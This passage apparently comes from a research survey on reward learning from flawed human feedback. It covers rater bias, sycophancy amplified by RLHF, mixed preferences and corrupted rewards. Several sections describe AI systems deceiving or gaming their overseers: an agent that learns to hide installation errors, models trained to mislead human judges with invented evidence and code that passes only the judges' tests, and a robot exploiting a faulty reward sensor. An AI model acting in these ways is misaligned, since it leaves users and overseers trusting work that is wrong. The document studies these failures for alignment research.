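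They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained in the usual way, with the same β for every comparison, gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time. With adjusted βs, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

A learner normally fails when most of the choices it learns from are wrong, so the improvement must come from the language model's judgments about which choices are biased. For a single question with three biased choices for every sound one, the sound answer gets the higher score exactly when the β of the sound choices is more than three times that of the biased ones. This requires the language model to recognize the bias. On the 21 types of bias that it identified with over 85% accuracy, adjusting β raised the share of unbiased answers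 by more than 80 percentage points over the usual training. On the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point.

The method therefore replaces an assumption about raters with one about the language model that checks them. Horter and colleagues also used some known answers. They corrected the language model's scores with 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, and chose k and θ by how well these values separated sound preferences from biased ones. Their raters were simulated, and real raters might have biases that are harder to spot.

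### When raters reward agreement

Developers already know about one bias, people's liking for agreement. A chatbot is sycophantic if it endorses a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common.

In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model, reflecting the raters' preference for agreement, scores every agreeing reply 1 point higher than every correction. With that preference unchanged, the chatbot agrees about 40% of the time at s = 1 and about 83% at s = 3.

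When scores vary within each group of replies, weak optimization increases sycophancy if agreeing replies score higher on average. Strong optimization depends more on the highest scores, so a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies don't score higher on average.

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing replies and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. The sign of this average may not match what raters prefer in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is outrageous. The average log-odds are then slightly below zero, so the learned reward favours correction on average.

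Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in publicly available reward models. For each factual question, in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment confirms that a reward model that favors agreement makes a chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't establish how much of that preference came from the raters.

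Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would return the chatbot to agreeing 20% of the time. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least. But developers would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when a reply agrees with them. The researchers have not tested the penalty in training.

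### Raters who want different things

So far we have assumed that every rater has the same values. A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's choices treats any disagreement as noise around a shared scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a few need the information badly.

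Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of raters have high incomes and 20% have low incomes, values run from 0 to 1, and every rater is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10.

| | High-income raters (80%) | Low-income raters (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the reply with grant information | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Value of the reply without it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Chance of choosing the reply with it | 27% | 99.8% | 41% |

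The reply with the information is worth more on average, but it wins only 41% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower. Low-income raters already choose it nearly every time, so raising its value to them from 0.6 to 1 would barely change the 41%.

A better analysis of the same votes wouldn't help, because a population in which everyone slightly preferred the reply without the information would also produce a 41% split. For that population, leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons from a mixed population don't determine the ranking by average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for anonymous preferences.

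Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when the majority in every pair prefers the output with the higher average value. The two rankings agree under some conditions, such as when the differences between raters amount to independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every output. Borda count also gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but would be desirable if the extreme preferences belonged to fanatics.

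The same thing happens when raters follow different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained on the harmlessness choices for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply rather than one, and judged replies by the bottom of the range. The best version reduced the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range shows that raters are applying different standards, but someone still has to decide that caution is the right response.

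Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average value a training method can lose in this way. They define its distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. In the grant example the ratio is 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. When each rater makes a single comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

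(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 5 for β = 10. To prove this, they imagine a small minority who value one special option at 1 and a majority who place a tiny value on everything else. They choose the sizes of the groups so that every pair splits 50–50. The special option is about five times as valuable on average as any other, but the data contain nothing that singles it out.

The bound grows with β, so the worst case is worse when raters are more reliable. Reliable raters make fewer errors, which leaves less evidence of how strongly people feel.

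RLHF can do considerably worse than this bound. When developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting behaviour, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose outputs win at least half of comparisons against those of any permitted rival, always meets the bound. But in the grant example, it would also leave out the information, because the reply without it wins 59% of the time.

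### Asking the same rater again

Developers can learn more about why raters disagree by asking each rater more than once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split among anonymous raters could mean that every rater is unsure, that half of them firmly prefer each option, or that nobody has a preference but the form required a choice. Letting raters answer "no preference" reveals how common the last case is. Asking the same person again reveals lasting disagreement between raters. In the grant example, two answers from the same rater would differ about 32% of the time, and two answers from different raters about 49% of the time. These rates would be equal if all raters had the same values.

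Finding the ranking by average value takes more repetition. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that β is known and that each rater's repeated answers are independent. If the average values of two options differ by at least Δ, the number of repetitions needed per rater grows only with log(1/Δ), and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate. With the obvious method, which estimates each rater's preference within the permitted range and averages the estimates, the number grows with 1/Δ².

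The logarithm can hide a large constant. One of their better methods scores a rater who chooses an option W times out of d by (H_W − H_(d−W))/β, where H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. In the grant example, this estimate favours the reply with the information, on average, only once each rater has answered at least 33 times. With fewer answers, it still understates how much the low-income raters care. By comparison, Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user, and users seldom voted on the same question more than once.

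Raters also remember their earlier answers. If they just repeat those answers, the repetitions show who disagrees, but not how strongly anyone feels or why people disagree. For example, a rater who never checks figures will pass the same faulty summary every time, and so will a rater who checks them and doesn't mind the mistake.

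## Knowing what the rater saw and believed

A careful rater with the right values can still give wrong feedback if they can't see part of the work. For example, the people rating the robot hand wanted it to grasp the object and were wrong only about whether it had done so.

Reward learning usually ignores this kind of error by treating a rating as a judgment of what the AI system did, although a rater can only judge what they think it did. The error differs from limited attention, which makes evidence the rater can see affect the rating less. Here, the rater may lack the evidence or confidently misread it.

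Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of such partial observation. The AI system produces a sequence of events, s, and the rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log or a video. The rater forms a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the observation. They then score the observation by its expected value:

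apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all s,

where G(s), the return, is the total value of the events. Raters choose between observations by the Boltzmann rule, with apparent values in place of real ones. A learner that doesn't allow for this will take the apparent value as its target, and with unlimited feedback it will train the system to do whatever looks best.

### Hiding failures and overdoing visible effort

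In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a rater reads the log of an agent that can install software and hide error messages. A successful installation prints a message even if the agent hides errors, so if the log doesn't mention the software, the agent either skipped the installation or failed and hid the error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success is worth 6, skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user doesn't know about it. Installation succeeds half the time. A rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 20% chance it hides a failure, so values it at −2.

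| What the agent does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | −2 | 2 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to suppress errors. The rater would judge a silent log worse than one showing an error message only if they thought silent logs hid a failure more than half the time.

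The rater's 20% estimate may have been accurate when the agent was untrained and often skipped installations, but after training, every silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would value that policy correctly on average, however little the rater saw, but they consider this case unrealistic.

Training can also go wrong when the rater is too suspicious. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the agent can switch on a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the installation, training favours the log, although a quiet success would be better. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

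They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither requires any intention on the agent's part. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the outcomes of a policy, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best in both apparent and true value, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training on appearances leads away from the best policy in this way, provided the events fully determine what the rater sees.

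### Correcting for a known belief

If developers had known that the raters thought the robot hand was grasping the object, they could have attributed the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera. Lang and colleagues work out the limits of this correction when the learner knows exactly what the rater believes.

Adding a function G′ to the true return G leaves the ratings unchanged if G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs after every possible observation. If we write the beliefs as a matrix B with one row per observation, this means G′ is in the kernel of B, the set of vectors that B maps to zero. G′ must also be a return that some reward function could produce. If zero is the only function that meets both conditions, comparisons determine the return up to a constant, which is harmless.

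Of the two installation examples, only the second passes this test. In the first, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. A learner could give a very high value to success with errors suppressed, offset it with a low value for ordinary success, and still fit every rating. It might then go on suppressing errors despite having a perfect model of the rater.

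Lang and colleagues tried the correction on a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in all four, and training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the return was still ambiguous according to the theory, and they attributed the success to luck.

They also prove that the assumed beliefs don't have to be exactly right. If knowing the rater's beliefs exactly would determine the return, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be very large, though, when the beliefs only just rule out the ambiguity.

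### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down a probability for every sequence of events that might lie behind a coding agent's day of work. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. They write, in effect,

true value of an output = Σ λᵢ × Rᵢ

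rating of an output = Σ εᵢ × Rᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, εᵢ is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and Rᵢ is how much the rater values it. The belief map, ε, takes each observation to the list of features the rater believes in. The learner knows ε, λ and the ratings, and has to find R. It may also know in advance that R belongs to some restricted set, V.

They call a belief model complete if every change to R that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves all the true values the same. If ε is the linear map from R to ratings and λ is the linear map from R to true values, the condition is ker(ε) ∩ V ⊆ ker(λ). A complete model lets the learner recover the true value of every output. A model is complete if the real feature list of every possible output is a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater has believed outputs to have.

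The code-review example shows how a model can be incomplete. A reviewer rates four blocks of code, and four features matter: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability, which the reviewer misses. The reviewer believes that none of the blocks has a vulnerability, so the entry for vulnerabilities is zero in every row of the belief map. Suppose the reviewer values validity at 3 and a vulnerability at −5. The flawed block gets a rating of 3. All four ratings would be the same if the reviewer valued a vulnerability at +5, so a learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are desirable.

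Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, which is also valid and has a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice. With the same invented values, its rating is −2, so the learner can infer that a vulnerability lowers a block's score by 5. It can then score the earlier block at −2 as well, although the reviewer gave it 3.

This correction depends on knowing which vulnerability the reviewer missed. A learner that assumed the reviewer had noticed both would have scores of 3 and −2 for blocks with identical features. A least-squares fit would average them and put the penalty for a vulnerability at 2.5. If the reviewer missed nine out of ten vulnerabilities, the estimated penalty would fall to 0.5.

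Prior knowledge about values can also make a model complete. If the learner knew that a vulnerability is exactly as bad as validity is good, the original four blocks would be enough. But that is an assumption about what the reviewer wants, which the ratings of those four blocks couldn't test.

### Errors that build up over a long task

A learner may also have to work out a hidden situation for itself. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that updates its beliefs at each step of a task, using a slightly wrong model of how situations change and what they make visible. These are the learner's beliefs, not the rater's. The average error in them after t steps is at most

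c × (1 − α^t)/(1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

Here c is the error the flawed model adds at each step, and α is the largest fraction of the old error that can carry over to the next step. The total never exceeds 2c if α is 0.5, or 10c if α is 0.9. The result requires α to be below 1.

The two κs run from 0 to 1. κ_P measures how much the possible next situations overlap for any two starting situations, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations overlap. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6, so the next situation must depend only weakly on the current one at every step. Many tasks for AI agents aren't like that. A failed installation stays failed until someone fixes it, which makes κ_P close to zero and normally pushes α above 1. The bound then no longer guarantees that the errors stay small, though they still might, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

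When the bound holds, Zolnouri and Cayci extend it to the error in the learned reward. Part of that error shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part caused by the flawed model doesn't. They also assume that people's choices follow the beliefs a correct model would produce, so their guarantee doesn't cover a rater who has been fooled.

### A test with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. They used two small language models, one for answering questions about long passages and one for programming. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar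 arguments. They rewarded the programming model for any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

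| Training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Human error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The judges hadn't become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but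 it failed the judge's first test. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than training in general.

The reward was more flawed than Wen's team reported. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. The question-answering model was therefore unlikely to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team told them that these limits were a deliberate part of a realistic design, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention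 them.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

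They did not repeat the human study, so their work doesn't show whether people would find the corrected model's remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. They also didn't retrain the other two versions. Given their results, the original study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence for Lang and colleagues' mechanism, because a reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of partial observation, and training against it produced arguments that also fooled people who could see the passage.

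### Who could supply the rater's beliefs

Developers can record what a rater saw, but it is much harder to know what the rater concluded from it. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a substitute for the rater's real belief model if the substitute is complete and can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the real model allows. They propose building the substitute from an advanced AI model, using its internal representations as the features.

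The proposal is most plausible when information is missing from the rater's view. Developers could then give the reward model only what the rater saw while training it on the ratings, and give it the full record when it scores outputs. This would suit the robot hand and installation log examples.

It is much less plausible when the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it, as with the tangled programs, because the substitute must misunderstand the work in the same way as the rater. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They have tested neither idea, and they say their "most precarious assumption" is that such a belief map can be built. A model prompted to imitate a person might give a person's answers while representing the truth internally.

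The assumption also becomes less plausible as outputs get harder to inspect. Completeness requires raters to notice each kind of flaw that matters at least some of the time, unless the learner has other knowledge about the raters' values. If no rater ever recognizes a certain kind of vulnerability, the ratings contain no information about how bad it is, and even a perfect model of the raters' beliefs can't recover it. Training can make this worse by steering the system towards flaws that raters miss.

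Developers could instead try to give raters more information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones based on full inspections, or letting raters question the AI system about what it did. An opposing debater might point out hidden evidence. Full inspections could supply the missing rating in the code-review example if the inspectors can recognize the vulnerability. Questioning the system requires a way to get honest answers. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from their model's internal activity, using a method that had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their model it did little better than guessing.

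## Errors that are rare or limited in size

Developers usually don't know enough about a rater to correct for the rater's beliefs. A less demanding approach is to assume only that the mistakes are few or small, whatever their cause. Researchers call this assumption bounded corruption. The term covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, because a guarantee that holds for the worst possible placement of wrong answers also holds for a tired rater's mistakes.

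The bound can apply to several quantities. In the table, p is the chance that a rater picks a given output, p* is the chance that an ideal rater would pick it, and c is the amount by which the rater misperceives the difference in value between two outputs.

| What has a limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| The share of wrong labels | At most εN of N comparisons are wrong |
| The total distortion | The gaps between p and p*, added up over all rounds, come to at most ω |
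| The distortion in each round, which fades | In round t, the size of c is at most C·t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1 |
| The number of places where feedback is wrong | None among a known set of safe states, and at most q elsewhere |

Feedback can meet one of these conditions but not another. If a rater keeps getting 1% of comparisons wrong, the share of errors stays within its limit, but the total distortion grows without bound.

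### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

Everitt and colleagues, whose regret bound Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed, studied an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. A corruption function turns the true reward of a state into the observed one, and in most states the two are equal. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there, although the true reward is small.

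If the corruption function can be anything, the observed rewards give no information about the true ones. The proof replaces every true reward R with 1 − R, a reversal like the one in the Nadia example, and some corruption function will still produce the same observed rewards. The rewards the robot gets for baking cakes could therefore be the error, and its owners could want it in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues limited the number of corrupt states. They assumed that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They rejected the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one because all their examples violate it. In their shower example, the observed reward is much higher than the true one.

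Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't sufficient by itself, even in an easy environment where the agent can go anywhere, stay as long as it likes and find plenty of states with decent rewards. With 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, the worst-case loss is still 99% of the maximum reward. An agent that maximizes observed reward can end up in a corrupt state where observed reward is high but true reward is low. A more careful agent, which treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, does no better in the worst case, because it knows how many states may be corrupt but not which ones. Whichever state it prefers, the same observations could have come from a world in which that state is corrupt.

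### Judging a state from somewhere else

The robot has a problem because it learns about the shower only while standing in it. Decoupled feedback, as Everitt and colleagues call it, lets an agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should spend its day in the shower.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it receives information about a reward, not on the state the information describes. If at most q states corrupt information, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. For example, if at most two states are corrupt and the agent receives reports about the shower's reward from five different states, at least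 three of the reports are correct, and because correct reports agree, the majority is right.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's value only from that state, so the condition fails if any risky state might be corrupt. Careful human evaluations back in the laboratory can satisfy the condition. Stories can too, because they can describe almost any situation and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because an action mostly reveals the value of states a few steps away.

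A second camera would have provided a decoupled view of the robot hand that hovered in front of the first. But the argument holds only if the fault stays in one place, and many human errors occur wherever the person is. A rater who never checks figures will misjudge the same summary in any setting, and five such raters will give five matching wrong reports. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that they developed the assumption for faulty sensors and that an irrational human or a mistaken evaluation probably calls for different assumptions.

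### Choosing at random among good-looking options

An agent that can't check its observed rewards against a second source can still avoid relying entirely on the option with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor the idea of a quantilising agent, which picks at random among all the options whose observed reward exceeds some threshold.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one of them is corrupt, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 32 states reach it. An agent that picks at random among those states has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, so on average it earns at least about 0.94 and loses at most about 0.06. An agent that always picks the top-scoring state can lose nearly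 everything.

In small simulated grids with one corrupt tile, a standard learning algorithm got stuck on that tile and earned almost no true reward. The best quantilising agent averaged 0.38 when the grid had one good tile, 0.62 when it had two and 0.77 when it had four, though individual runs varied widely. The method therefore depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. That may be true of ways to tidy a room but is much less plausible for proofs of a hard theorem, where a convincing wrong answer may be far easier to find than a right one.

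### A small share of wrong comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) also limits the number of errors, in this case among the comparisons used for RLHF. It assumes that an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and alter up to an ε share of it, changing labels, outputs or both. It also assumes that the remaining comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and that value is a weighted sum of known features.

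The learner looks for the reward that best explains a 1 − ε share of the comparisons and ignores the rest. In practice, it fits a reward, drops the comparisons that fit worst, and repeats. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward still compatible with the data.

How much a limit on corruption helps depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the differences that matter between outputs. If coverage is good in every direction, the loss is roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or with the fourth root of ε. For 1% corruption, these three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, but they are multiplied by other factors, which can be large. Under good coverage, for instance, making a task ten times as long can multiply the bound on the loss by a thousand. *A Unified Theoretical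 Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reported that an error in the original proof had left another factor out of that bound.

This tolerance does not extend to the thousand-label example, where a 10% error rate was impossible to correct, because the first bound divides ε by ξ, a number that measures how well the data cover the least-covered feature. If only a tenth of the comparisons reveal anything about invented figures, ξ is at most about a tenth. Dividing an ε of 10% by a tenth gives a loss of about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Tolerance for rare errors is useful only when the errors are rare within each kind of question as well as overall.

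The strongest recent guarantee of this type comes from Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. If α is the corrupted share, the loss is at most proportional to

coverage × (statistical error + α),

where a larger coverage factor means that the data represent the best policy less well. Earlier work had √α in place of α, so at 1% corruption the last term shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. The improvement came from a better analysis of an existing algorithm. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), dependence on the corrupted share itself, rather than its root, is also the best possible in closely related problems.

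However, Weng and colleagues use a milder definition of corruption. Each label independently has a probability α, below one half, of coming from an arbitrary bad source, so no comparison is much more likely than another to get a corrupt label. Raters who never check figures get certain comparisons wrong every time, so they don't fit this definition even if those comparisons are rare.

In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) add a noise term for each comparison to the Bradley–Terry formula and penalize the learner for relying on it, so the learner can treat only a few badly fitting labels as noise. Their method's error rates match the best known for clean data. A general preference for long answers affects too many comparisons to be treated as occasional noise, so they use a separate penalty on length, and a developer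 has to choose its strength.

### A limited total, and errors that fade

If a fixed share of labels is wrong, more data reduces the statistical error but not the error caused by the wrong labels, so the loss stays above some minimum. A limit on the total distortion is a stronger assumption because it makes mistakes a shrinking fraction of the feedback as more data is collected, so the learner can eventually get arbitrarily close to the best policy.

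*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources of feedback, each with total distortion of at most ω over K rounds. The paper's method has total regret of about √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can do substantially better. With 10,000 rounds and an ω of 20, this regret is about 70 for four sources and 30 for a hundred. Adding more sources cannot bring it below 20. A learner that treats the labels as unbiased can have regret of about ω√K, which is 2,000 in this example.

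An ω of 20 is a strict limit, since a source that is off by one percentage point in every round accumulates a distortion of 100 over the same period. The limit must also hold for any policies the learner might try, including one that finds a blind spot and stays there. Distortion would then accumulate every round, so the assumption in effect rules out lasting blind spots in raters that a policy could exploit.

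Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, limit the number of flipped labels to C and let an adversary choose which ones to flip. Their learner gives less weight to comparisons involving features it has little data on, where one flip would do the most damage. The performance lost to corruption is proportional to C. This loss can be ten times as large if the developer wants a good average over the worst 10% of outcomes instead of over all outcomes, because the wrong labels may all concern the rare disasters that the developer most wants to avoid. The ordinary loss from learning rises only about threefold.

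People might also make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, call feedback ρ-imperfect if the distortion in round t satisfies

|c_t| ≤ C·t^(ρ−1).

At ρ = 1, the distortion need never fade. At ρ = 0.5, its limit falls to a tenth of the original by round 100 and a hundredth by round 10,000. Total distortion over T rounds grows no faster than T^ρ, and the best achievable regret grows with √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. Ignoring constants, that regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 for ρ = 0.5, 1,000 for ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 for ρ = 1. Distortion therefore adds almost nothing to regret if it fades at least as fast as 1/√t, but it can prevent the learner from ever finding the best option if it doesn't fade.

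Cheng and colleagues had expected learning to be easier when a person's errors decline gradually than when a saboteur introduces the same total error. Their results suggest it may not be, although the comparison isn't exact because the earlier results on sabotage concern different settings. If they are right, the small total helps and the gradual decline adds nothing. The assumption that people's errors decline can also fail, since a user with confirmation bias of the kind Biechy and colleagues analysed can keep misperceiving a favourite option indefinitely.

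### The best of a hundred

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a chatbot's outputs correctly but gives the other 1%, which are worthless, higher scores than anything else. A developer who checks a random sample will find the reward model about 99% accurate.

The developer now uses best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. An overrated answer wins whenever the N answers include at least one. If the samples are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100, and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Drawing more samples makes the reward model's rare errors more likely to decide the outcome, even though its accuracy stays the same.

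Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out this trade-off in general. They measure the reward model's error as the mean squared error over the outputs of the original model, before any selection. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with true values between 0 and 1, the loss from best-of-N is at most

coverage/N + √(N × mean squared error).

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. In the example, if the worthless answers get a score of 1, the mean squared error is 0.01, and the second term reaches 1, the whole range of values, at N = 100. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on mathematical word problems. As N increased, accuracy first improved and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept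 rising.

A better method can avoid the decline, but a small average error can still do harm. Suppose the best policy writes only answers from the top 1% of the original model's output, which makes the coverage factor 100. Huang and colleagues prove that with a mean squared error of 0.01, for any method there is some case in which it loses at least a quarter of the range. They also give a more cautious algorithm that matches this limit up to a constant and doesn't fall below its guaranteed level as N grows.

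Researchers call this decline overoptimization. It was already familiar in practice from OpenAI's summarization work. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring how true reward falls as a model trains harder against a learned reward.

### When errors have heavy tails

Developers usually guard against overoptimization by penalizing the trained model for drifting from the original one. Whether this works depends on how large the rare errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as the true value plus an error. It proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward, even after the penalty is subtracted, while its outputs are hardly better than before training. Heavy-tailed roughly means that enormous errors are rare, but not rare enough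 to ignore.

A model can raise its average score a lot while changing very little. Suppose one output in a million gets a score that is 10,000 points too high. If the model learns to write such outputs once in a thousand times, its average score rises by about 10 points. The usual penalty, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, rises by only about 0.006. The other 99.9% of its outputs can stay as they were.

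If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, training improves the true value, and a weak enough penalty allows an improvement of any size. Light tails are not enough without independence. Capping every score would remove heavy tails but leave the best-of-100 problem in place, because the reward model there overrates exactly the worthless outputs. Invented figures also break independence, since a summary that contains them earns an undeserved "yes" only because it is bad in a way raters miss.

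### Which outputs the error rate describes

An error bound therefore means little unless we know which questions or outputs it covers. In the best-of-100 example, the error rate is 1% across everything the chatbot writes but 63% across the answers that the reward model selects. The error distribution is the set of questions over which an error rate is measured, with their frequencies, and optimization changes it.

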